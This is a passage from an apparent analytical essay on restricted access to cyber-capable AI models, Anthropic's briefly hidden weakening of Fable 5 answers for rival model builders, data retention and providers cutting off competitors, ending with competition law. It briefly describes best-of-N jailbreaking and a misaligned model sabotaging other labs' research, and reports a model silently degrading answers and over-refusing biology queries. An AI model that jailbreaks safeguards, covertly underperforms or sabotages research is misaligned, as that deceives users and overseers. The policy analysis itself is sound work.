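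Other critics accept the danger but object to who has to wait for access. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the wait leaves banks, hospitals and utilities vulnerable for longer while attackers keep working on their own tools. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies Anthropic first chose were all American. In the same article Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, said that Mythos highlighted the problem of AI's concentration of power. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects cost and security to keep the best models from many countries, which undermines the plans of governments that assumed they could buy them. The June expansion to more than 15 countries addressed part of this criticism, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

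Lawfare, a publication on security law, grants that managed access can give defenders valuable time, but adds that restricting a model makes the developer's claims about it harder to verify. This makes the argument with Marcus difficult to settle, because Anthropic and partners who had received Mythos free were the ones who could test it most thoroughly in April.

### When exclusive access should end

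*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the length of exclusive access as an economic problem. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown weaknesses. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one weakness to break in. A period of exclusive access gives the bank a defensive window, in which it can remove weaknesses before an attack begins. Liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that window.

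More liability makes the bank repair more, but it can do more harm than good, because an attacker who expects the repairs strikes sooner and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. When the window is longer, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker is still shut out. Full liability is best if the window is long enough, but the losses from keeping the model from everyone else can favour a shorter window and partial liability. Gans obtains these results for a bank whose exposure is small to begin with.

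In Gans's analysis, the best policy is to withhold the AI model, stage access to it or release it immediately, depending on the circumstances. A simpler example, which leaves out liability and the attacker's haste, shows how each policy can be the best. Suppose releasing a model today would cause an expected harm of 100, and each month of exclusive access lets the bank halve the remaining harm. The public would gain 10 a month from the model over the next 12 months, after which it would be obsolete.

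| Months of exclusive access | Harm after release | Public benefit lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 40 | 46.25 |
| No release | 0 | 120 | 120 |

A three-month wait is best in this example. If the public instead gained 60 a month from the model, the first month of waiting would prevent a harm of 50 but forgo a benefit of 60, so the developer should release the model immediately. If the bank could repair nothing and release would cause a harm of 150, withholding the model would be best, since the loss from doing so would be 120.

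Exclusivity should therefore end when the public would lose more from another month of it than that month's repairs are worth. Gans finds that when a more capable model makes both sides search more productively, staged access is the best choice in more situations, but the exclusive period does not necessarily need to be longer. In the simple example, a bank that could halve the harm twice a month would need a window of only two months.

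Attackers may also obtain a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that defenders get a useful head start only if they put their repairs in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If both the defenders' and the attackers' times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next month never changes, the probability of this is:

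probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the defenders' average repair time in years, λ is the same for the attackers' average time to a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Taking the middle of that range, nine months, as the attackers' average gives these results:

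| Length of window | Repairs take 3 months on average | Repairs take 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 44% | 14% |
| 6 months | 70% | 30% |
| 12 months | 75% | 39% |
| No end | 75% | 43% |

Extending the window beyond six months barely helps fast defenders, and slow defenders would gain far more from quicker repairs than from any extension. Anthropic's remark that patching had become the slow part is therefore important, and it supports the company's decision to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them.

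Commey adds that a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency may be able to steal a model, copy it by distillation or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can do none of these. If such attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction gives them an advantage. It may still be worth having because it stops casual attackers, who would not go to such trouble.

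*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to staged access. In its model, a defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker has fewer steps, and can also reverse-engineer a shipped repair to find the flaw it was meant to fix. The attacker still has fewer steps whether both sides get the new model or neither does. Defenders do better only when they have the stronger model to themselves for a while, a result that held across the range of abilities tested. However, the paper obtained those abilities from a panel of language models, so its estimates are a weak guide to how many weeks of exclusive access defenders should get in practice.

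The same paper cites evidence that attackers can now turn a repair into an attack in hours, rather than days or weeks. If exclusive access ends as soon as a company ships its repair, users who haven't installed it could therefore be exposed. Together, the models suggest that exclusive access should last until users have installed the important repairs or attackers have an equally good tool, whichever comes first. Anthropic instead promised wider release once its safeguards were good enough, and did not name a share of flaws that partners had to repair. That condition is reasonable for a model that will keep blocking dangerous requests, but it leaves Anthropic to judge when its safeguards are good enough.

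Mainstream models also catch up with restricted ones. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3%, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, scored 78.3%. Restricting one model achieves little once a mainstream model can do the same work. This may be why Anthropic's current programme controls access to cybersecurity abilities across several models.

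### Models that a company keeps for itself

In the most restrictive form of staged release, only the developer uses the model. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew it existed, and some partners had also used it for weeks. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, it could have repaired its own systems and reported flaws to others, but nobody else could have used the model to search their own private code.

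As the previous section explained, a restriction without exceptions is better evidence of a safety motive because the provider gives up sales. That reasoning is weaker when the provider can use the model in its own business. Stratechery's article on Mythos described how Microsoft put its own software and research ahead of Azure, its cloud service, when dividing scarce computing power. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure's growth figure would have been above 40 percent if Azure had received all the newest chips. An AI company likewise chooses between selling access to its best model and keeping it for its own use, and it has the incentive to favour its own products that Besanson described.

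Anthropic already has a product of this type, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses. It has run on Mythos 5 since August, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Customers get the restricted model's results but cannot give it other instructions. This spreads some of the benefit with less risk of misuse, but it also means that a security company without access to Mythos has to compete against a scanner that uses it.

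If a company keeps a model entirely internal, defenders get a head start only from what the company chooses to repair or report. Outsiders also have less information than they had about Mythos, because an internal model has no price, no partner list and no customers to describe what it can do.

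## Weakening a model for people who build competing models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the public version of the model behind Mythos 5. Fable 5 would give less effective help to anyone building a frontier language model, and Anthropic would not tell those users when it had weakened an answer. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the ability it held back from the public.

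### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed the plan in the model's system card, a long document that describes a company's tests of a new model and the safeguards it added. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the original wording, which Stratechery quotes at length. It feared speeding up AI development as a whole and helping other developers build equally risky models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had set out these concerns in a February risk report, and it admitted that it was uncertain how severe the risks were. It added that using software to enforce its contractual ban on building competing models would avoid helping the people most willing to break the ban.

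The limit mainly covered the software that prepares and runs the first and largest stage of a model's training, the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken an answer.

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The provider might, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general.
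- A steering vector changes the model's calculations while it works. At each stage the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The provider adds another list, v, multiplied by a strength α, and the model continues from h + αv. A well-chosen v makes some feature of the answer stronger or weaker.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and leaves the original ones alone. A provider can apply the extra set to some requests and leave it out for the rest.

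Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The company expected the launched version to affect little besides the model's usefulness for building frontier models.

Anthropic handled cybersecurity and biology requests openly from the start. The table compares that treatment with the limit on model development, before and after the company changed that limit.

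| | Cybersecurity and biology | Model development at launch | Model development after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers in the app | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| What the app's user sees | A notice naming the model | No notice | A notice naming the model |
| What a program gets through the API | A refusal with a reason, unless the developer has turned on a fallback model | An answer with no warning | A refusal with a reason, unless the developer has turned on a fallback model |

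Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic is small partly because few organisations train frontier models, but the effect on those that do could be large. If 0.1% of organisations produced all the affected traffic and used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would affect 30% of their use, or 3% if they used it ten times as much.

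Secrecy helps in practice because a determined rival can learn from a visible refusal which requests to rephrase. But it also prevents honest users from interpreting a bad result. Suppose a researcher asked Fable 5 to speed up a training program and the new version ran slower. The researcher's idea might be wrong, the model might have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic might have weakened the answer. Ordinary mistakes were common enough to make this a problem. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks before release and saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate research task, the model also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

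The hidden limit could also have made it harder to detect a danger that Anthropic takes seriously. The system card discusses whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. A company watching for that would have had to tell it apart from a weakness that Anthropic had introduced on purpose.

### The objections and the reversal

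Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled at the underhand way he had lost access to the best models for his work. He called Anthropic anti-science, and therefore anti-safety. His Interconnects essay on the limits, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the system card passage as the damaging part of the company's safety story.

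Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the unequal access rather than the secrecy. He argued that because Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, worried that the limit would affect researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. They would probably meet it only if they were training very large models or if a classifier misclassified their work, but such errors were likely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the model's visible safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and in those cases a user would at least know that it had happened.

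On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It revised the system card on 11 June, and Opus 4.8 took over the flagged requests.

The change addressed Ball's and Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about unequal access, because Anthropic kept the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if the motive was partly competitive, but he called hiding the limit a serious mistake.

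The weakening was also only partly "secret". Anthropic published the policy on the day it took effect, which a company intent on sabotage would have had no reason to do, but it concealed which answers it had weakened. For a user whose experiment had failed, that concealment mattered more than a general warning in a 319-page document.

By November the restrictions were easier to see, though not in every document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that in most applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work.

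The product page does not list model development among the restricted subjects, although Anthropic's developer documentation has a refusal label for it. The page recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, including ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. Anthropic can sell the model for that research and still block work on frontier language models without contradicting itself. But a company that gradually scales up its experiments will at some point move from the permitted research into the blocked work, and it may learn where the limit is only when a request fails.

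### The case for restricting other developers

Anthropic's safety argument depends first on its models being able to speed up AI research. In June the evidence for this was modest. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and did not see AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects that last several weeks. But a model can save researchers a lot of time without replacing them, so neither assessment ruled out a smaller effect.

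The evidence had become much stronger by November. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, though it thought full automation of AI research unlikely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. METR was not fully independent of Anthropic, since its summary for Mythos 5.2 drew partly on information from the company, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Still, Anthropic's worry looks better founded now than when the company acted on it in June.

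For the limit to be justified on safety grounds, faster AI research must also make the world less safe. The usual argument is that safeguards take time to build, so a dangerous ability that arrives sooner meets weaker defences. The crude biology block on Fable 5 at launch is an example. But the same models also speed up research into safeguards, and outside researchers need good models to do that research, so Lambert's charge that the limit was anti-safety has some force. Anthropic said most AI research would be unaffected, but it is still uncertain how large the risk is.

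The argument also depends on the slowed developers being less careful than Anthropic. The wording "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards" leaves open that some may be just as careful, yet the limit applies to all of them. A security team or a biologist can apply to a verification programme to get abilities that Fable 5.2 withholds, but the product page lists no such programme for AI developers that could demonstrate good safeguards. Offering one would fit the stated reason, and a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would avoid doing so. The absence may have an innocent explanation, since a competitor would have to open its laboratory to Anthropic to have its safeguards checked.

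Finally, the limit has to slow these developers down, which depends on what other models they can use. FrontierCode is a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. On its hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so in June a developer who lost access to Fable had much weaker alternatives. Those alternatives have since improved. On a newer version of the test, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. OpenAI and Google can also use their own models, so the limit has the least effect on the companies most able to build a dangerous model.

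### The case that Anthropic was protecting its lead

The competition argument begins with the fact that Anthropic keeps the full ability while rivals get Opus 4.8 for the same kind of work. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, and one example in the system card is an investigation into steering a model. Giving rivals a weaker tool is a form of raising rivals' costs, because they need more staff time to reach the same result.

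How much Anthropic gains from limiting rivals' use of Fable depends on how much better Fable is than the next best tool. Suppose AI lets Anthropic do 1.9 months of research in a month, as METR estimated, and lets a rival using other companies' models do 1.6. After a year, Anthropic has done 22.8 months of research and the rival 19.2, a gap of 3.6 months. If Fable would have raised the rival's rate to 1.7, the limit accounts for 1.2 months of that gap. The rival's rates are invented for this example. If the rival had its own model as good as Fable, the limit would account for none of the gap.

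The evidence that Anthropic set these limits for competitive reasons is mixed. The system card calls them "competitive use safeguards" in one heading, and the company tied them to a contract term against building competing models. It had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch, which gave it a reason to show investors a lasting lead. But it had written down the safety concern four months earlier, and it confined the limits to a small part of AI research. It could also have defended them on commercial grounds, as Mowshowitz does, without making any claim about danger.

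Both arguments can be right, but they conflict over Howard's objection, because Anthropic says it worries about the overall pace of AI development and its own research adds to that pace. Its policy makes sense as a safety measure only if a lead for Anthropic is safer than a closer race. People who believe this will regard the competitive advantage as part of the policy's purpose, but people who doubt it will see a company protecting itself. How Anthropic uses its lead would be better evidence than anything in the system card. Using the extra months to finish safeguards before the next release would support the safety argument, while releasing stronger models sooner would support the competition argument.

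### Does safety always suit the business?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks this overlap of motives is normal at Anthropic. He argues that cheap copies soon erode the value of any model, so AI companies need to get closer to users and learn from how they work. He says Anthropic also wants the final say over how people use AI, and that it explains policies serving these ends as safety measures. Thompson thinks its leaders sincerely believe that only they take the danger seriously enough, and he compares them to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such policy also helps the business. He considered the hidden limit especially revealing because it showed that Anthropic could and would silently alter a model, something the Pentagon already feared.

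Thompson's other main example is the rule that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule took effect on 9 June and changed the terms only for organisations whose data Anthropic had previously agreed not to keep. Anthropic already kept the data of ordinary subscribers.

The safety reason is plausible because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A provider that discards each request after answering it cannot see the pattern. Under Anthropic's rules, only a small group of approved staff may read flagged conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records every access.

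Thompson noticed that the same records would be extremely useful for improving models. Anthropic had promised not to train on them, but it had not given up its own access, for example by storing them with a third party. He suspected that Anthropic would eventually start using the data, perhaps citing safety again, unless the rule drove away a significant number of customers.

So far Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to move the records into customers' own storage. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). It had worked on the plan with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Storage under the customer's control comes close to the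 guarantee that Thompson found missing, and a company that mainly wanted the data would be unlikely to offer it.

In the same announcement, Anthropic exempted eligible customers from retention before the replacement for it existed, although it had first called retention a requirement for these models. It also warned that criminals have stolen business customers' login details, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring the customers' traffic. The exempted customers may be low-risk, but business interest still seems to have loosened a safety rule here, whereas Thompson expected it to inspire new ones.

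Other restrictions hurt Anthropic from the start. Terminal-Bench, which programmers use to compare products, tests how well a model does programming work through the command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. Fable 5 scored 84.3% because its safeguards handed the work to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of the trials, which reduced Anthropic's lead to 0.9 points.

The biology safeguards probably cost Anthropic more. In September, after Anthropic had made them more precise, LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reported that the new model reasoned better but refused many biological queries. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks. Drug companies are wealthy customers, and Anthropic has no competing drug business to protect by turning them away.

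Thompson could reply that these losses are smaller than they look. Anthropic still sells the Opus models that take over many of the blocked requests, and vetted customers can get the full abilities. An unrestricted Fable would have earned more, but Anthropic was not willing to release one, so the safeguards made the June sales possible. This reply is weaker for biology customers who cannot get approval and may go to a competitor. Thompson's claim fits the limit on model development much better, because that limit affected very little traffic and hindered Anthropic's rivals.

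## Cutting off rivals and the companies they buy

Closing a competitor's account is a simpler way to hinder it than secretly weakening a model's answers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI closed such accounts, or announced that they would, at least four times between June 2025 and August 2026. In two of those cases, the customer was a company that a rival was buying or had just bought.

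A provider might cut off a rival because the provider is short of computing power, because the rival broke its terms, or because the rival's access is dangerous. A shortage should also affect how the provider treats other customers. If the rival broke the terms, the provider should be able to say which clause it broke and when. If the provider cites danger, the rival's access should be more dangerous than that of the customers who keep theirs.

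### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made an editor in which AI models write and change code. It offered models from several providers, including Claude. News outlets then reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion.

Anthropic soon told Windsurf that it would cut off nearly all of its direct capacity for three Claude models. It gave less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the models to free users and people trying its Pro plan, unless they added their own key from Anthropic. In *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*, Neowin called this a big barrier but thought some programmers would put up with it to use Claude.

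Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the cutoff by saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and by pointing to limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had said when he disclosed the cutoff earlier that his company wanted to pay for the full capacity, The American Bazaar reported.

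Mohan's offer to pay does not disprove the shortage, because a provider without enough capacity for everyone has to turn away some paying customers. But a shortage doesn't explain why Windsurf was the customer that lost out, whereas Kaplan's remark about OpenAI does.

The timing of the cutoff's end also suggests that OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf was the reason for it. That deal collapsed in July, and on 14 July Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, agreed to buy Windsurf. By 16 July, after six weeks of restricted access, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had been adding capacity, so the timing could be partly a coincidence.

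### OpenAI and xAI

On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models at coding, writing and handling dangerous requests. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, breaking Anthropic's terms against building competing services. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models was standard practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

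No outside users lost anything. Anthropic also said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so in this case safety was a reason to limit the cutoff.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor, a code editor similar to Windsurf. In a message that reached the press, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. He expected the staff to become less productive, but thought the loss would push xAI to build its own coding products. Wu's account is second-hand, but it describes a rule based only on who the customer is, and it mentions neither a shortage nor a danger.

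### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff on 12 November, 76 days away, which the company said was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would keep existing models until then but would not get any new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

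Cursor's users would have kept some access after the shutoff. OpenAI told them they could enter their own API keys, install its Codex coding agent inside Cursor, or connect through a cloud company such as Amazon. Their own keys would work for chat and for agents running on their own computers, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool. Users would also pay OpenAI separately for API use, because a ChatGPT subscription does not cover it.

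The expected damage to Cursor was small. Co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Truell had an interest in reassuring customers, and the figure leaves out any demand for Astra. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* quotes Musk as saying he "couldn't care less". Truell, however, said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

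The shutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal will bring Astra to more developers and businesses.

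### The reasons side by side

| Customer | Notice | Shortage | Breach of terms | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Less than a week | Yes, along with OpenAI's planned purchase | Not alleged | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | None reported | Not mentioned | Yes, by OpenAI's staff | Anthropic kept access open for safety tests |
| xAI staff | None reported | Not mentioned | Not alleged; a policy on competitors | Not mentioned |
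| Cursor | 76 days, then an extension | Not mentioned | Yes, by other companies of Musk's | In part |

In each of the first three cases, Anthropic only had to stop serving certain accounts. It did not claim that the customer was dangerous, and it did not need a classifier or a special version of the model. These cases are evidence against the idea that providers usually use safety controls to exclude rivals, because Anthropic had a simpler method and used it openly.

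There are only four cases, however, and open cutoffs are the easiest to find. A company knows immediately when it loses its account, but it may never find out that it is getting worse answers. The cases are good evidence that a provider can cut off a company without a safety pretext, but weaker evidence that no provider has used one.

Anthropic's treatment of SpaceX also suggests that commercial relations matter a lot. In January, Anthropic reportedly cut off xAI staff's access to Claude in Cursor. By August, Cursor belonged to the same group as xAI, yet hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to give Claude in Cursor more computing power. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) contrasts this with Windsurf and suggests Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computers.

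That is an analyst's inference. Anthropic may instead have seen OpenAI as a bigger competitive threat than SpaceX, or Cursor may have been too valuable a customer to lose. All of these explanations are commercial.

### What "safety at scale" could mean

OpenAI's statement on Cursor is mostly about broken contracts. It says Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Safety comes up in two places. OpenAI says it normally uses custom contracts with large partners, partly to ensure that a product "provides for safety at scale". It also claims "a new level of accountability" for how people use Astra, and links the model's name to a post about critical cybersecurity capabilities.

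These phrases could describe a real safety problem. A company like Cursor sends OpenAI requests from a huge number of programmers. If the model can carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI would need the company to help with investigations and to identify each user separately, so that OpenAI could suspend only the culprit. It might reasonably doubt a partner whose sister companies had broken their agreements. Programmers who use their own API keys have accounts directly with OpenAI, which IDC thinks could make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms.

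But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of failing to do any of this. It cited the change of owner and the earlier conduct of other companies in the group. OpenAI also kept the existing models available for 76 days, which suggests that it saw no urgent danger in them, though it may have had a separate concern about Astra.

Concern about distillation explains the decision better. Cursor handles many answers about writing, reviewing and debugging code, which would be useful for training a competing model like the one its new owner makes. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business released Grok 4.5 together in July, before the purchase was complete. IDC considers the risk serious but notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Distillation could also harm safety if the resulting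 model had weaker safeguards, but OpenAI did not make that argument in its statement.

IDC also sees a gain for Codex, because programmers who wanted OpenAI's best models in a product designed around them would have one less alternative to Codex. Besanson described the same incentive, in which a provider gives up fees from a toolmaker to win its users. If OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic was really 5%, few users would have switched over the loss of the existing models, and keeping Astra away from Cursor could have mattered more.

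The December agreement is evidence against that motive, since OpenAI gave the editor access to Astra. A company determined to reserve its best model for its own product would have let the deadline pass. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their answers, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. That explanation is consistent with a dispute about copying and compliance, but it is also possible that SpaceX offered better terms, and OpenAI's announcement gave too little detail to rule this out.

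### When the law requires a company to supply a rival

Cursor had no obvious legal right to OpenAI's models. European rules on switching between cloud services would not have helped. Constantin explains that they protect customers who leave a provider, not those whose provider stops serving them. Competition law can go further and force a company to deal with a rival. This "duty to deal" is an exception to the general freedom to choose one's customers.

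In the European Union, the duty applies only to a company that is dominant in some market. The classic test comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case in which a larger publisher refused to let a small Austrian newspaper use its home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set three conditions for calling such a refusal illegal.

1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked for access.
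2. That company cannot do without access, because no actual or potential substitute exists.
3. The refusal has no objective justification.

The newspaper could have used the post, shops or kiosks, so it was unlikely to meet the second condition. In 2025 the court relaxed that condition for platforms that their owners had built for other companies to use. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. Google could still defend the refusal by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

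A provider's API is also meant for other companies to build on, so the stricter 2025 rule could apply to a dominant provider. It would be hard to call OpenAI dominant based on the evidence from Cursor, because programmers could choose Claude or Grok from the same menu.

### Testing a safety reason

A dominant company that pleads safety has to show that the danger is genuine and that its response is proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would have worked. *Hilti* (1991) shows how a court can examine both. Hilti made nail guns for hard materials and tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, saying those nails were unsafe. The court observed that Britain already had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court said it was not a dominant company's job to remove products that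 it considered dangerous or inferior.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nail guns had a regulator with the power to test a rival's nails, while a provider that detects misuse of a model may be the only one able to stop it quickly. But a court could still ask when the provider first recorded the danger, whether it told anyone, and whether it treated other customers who posed the same danger in the same way. (Makers of phones and printers have pleaded security too, as a later section describes.)

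On these questions, OpenAI would have a fairly good case that its concern was genuine and a weaker case that its response was proportionate. Musk's admission under oath was specific and public, and he made it before the purchase of Cursor, although it concerned xAI and not Cursor. The December agreement shows that a milder measure than a cutoff was eventually available. If the technical work behind that agreement did not exist in August, OpenAI could say that it had no better option then. But if the safeguards could have been in place earlier, a notice threatening to end all direct supply looks excessive, or like a bargaining tactic.

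### The WhatsApp case

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a case against Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, over a refusal of this kind. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the tools that businesses use to send WhatsApp messages. From 15 January 2026, the new terms excluded companies such as OpenAI, whose main product is an AI assistant, but an airline, for example, could still use AI to answer its passengers' questions. According to the Commission, the change left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

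The Commission opened an investigation in December. On 9 February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had probably abused a dominant position in messaging apps, and said it intended to impose interim measures. Such measures require a company to change its conduct while the investigation continues. To impose them, the Commission must show that the company has probably broken the law and that competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. It rarely uses this power. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years.

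The argument about damage depended on how people choose an assistant. The Commission saw WhatsApp as an important way for assistants to reach consumers, and feared that smaller companies would lose their chance to grow before a final decision. Meta replied that people could find assistants in app stores, on websites and in many other places.

Meta's main justification was that chatbots put a strain on its systems that their designers had not planned for. The excluded companies may well have sent a lot of messages, but Meta excluded companies by type of business, not by volume, so a small assistant had to leave while an airline with far more traffic could stay. Limits on the number of messages, like the rate limits that AI providers already use, would have addressed the strain more directly. In March Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for a fee, which suggests that its systems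 could handle them at some price, though a high enough fee can exclude a company as effectively as a ban.

WhatsApp is a stronger case for a duty to deal than any of the four AI cutoffs, because an assistant cannot bring WhatsApp's users along to another messaging app, while a code editor can offer another model. But the remedy is slow. Even on this fast track, the Commission took 67 days from opening its investigation to announcing that it intended to act, which is longer than Windsurf went without access.

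### The United States

American courts rarely impose a duty to deal. In *Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court recognised a company's general right to choose its customers. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth, and even refused to sell it lift tickets at full price. The court upheld the verdict against the owner, which had given up sales and its customers' goodwill to hurt a smaller competitor. In *Trinko* (2004) the court described that ruling as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability for monopolists, and it has not expanded that liability since.

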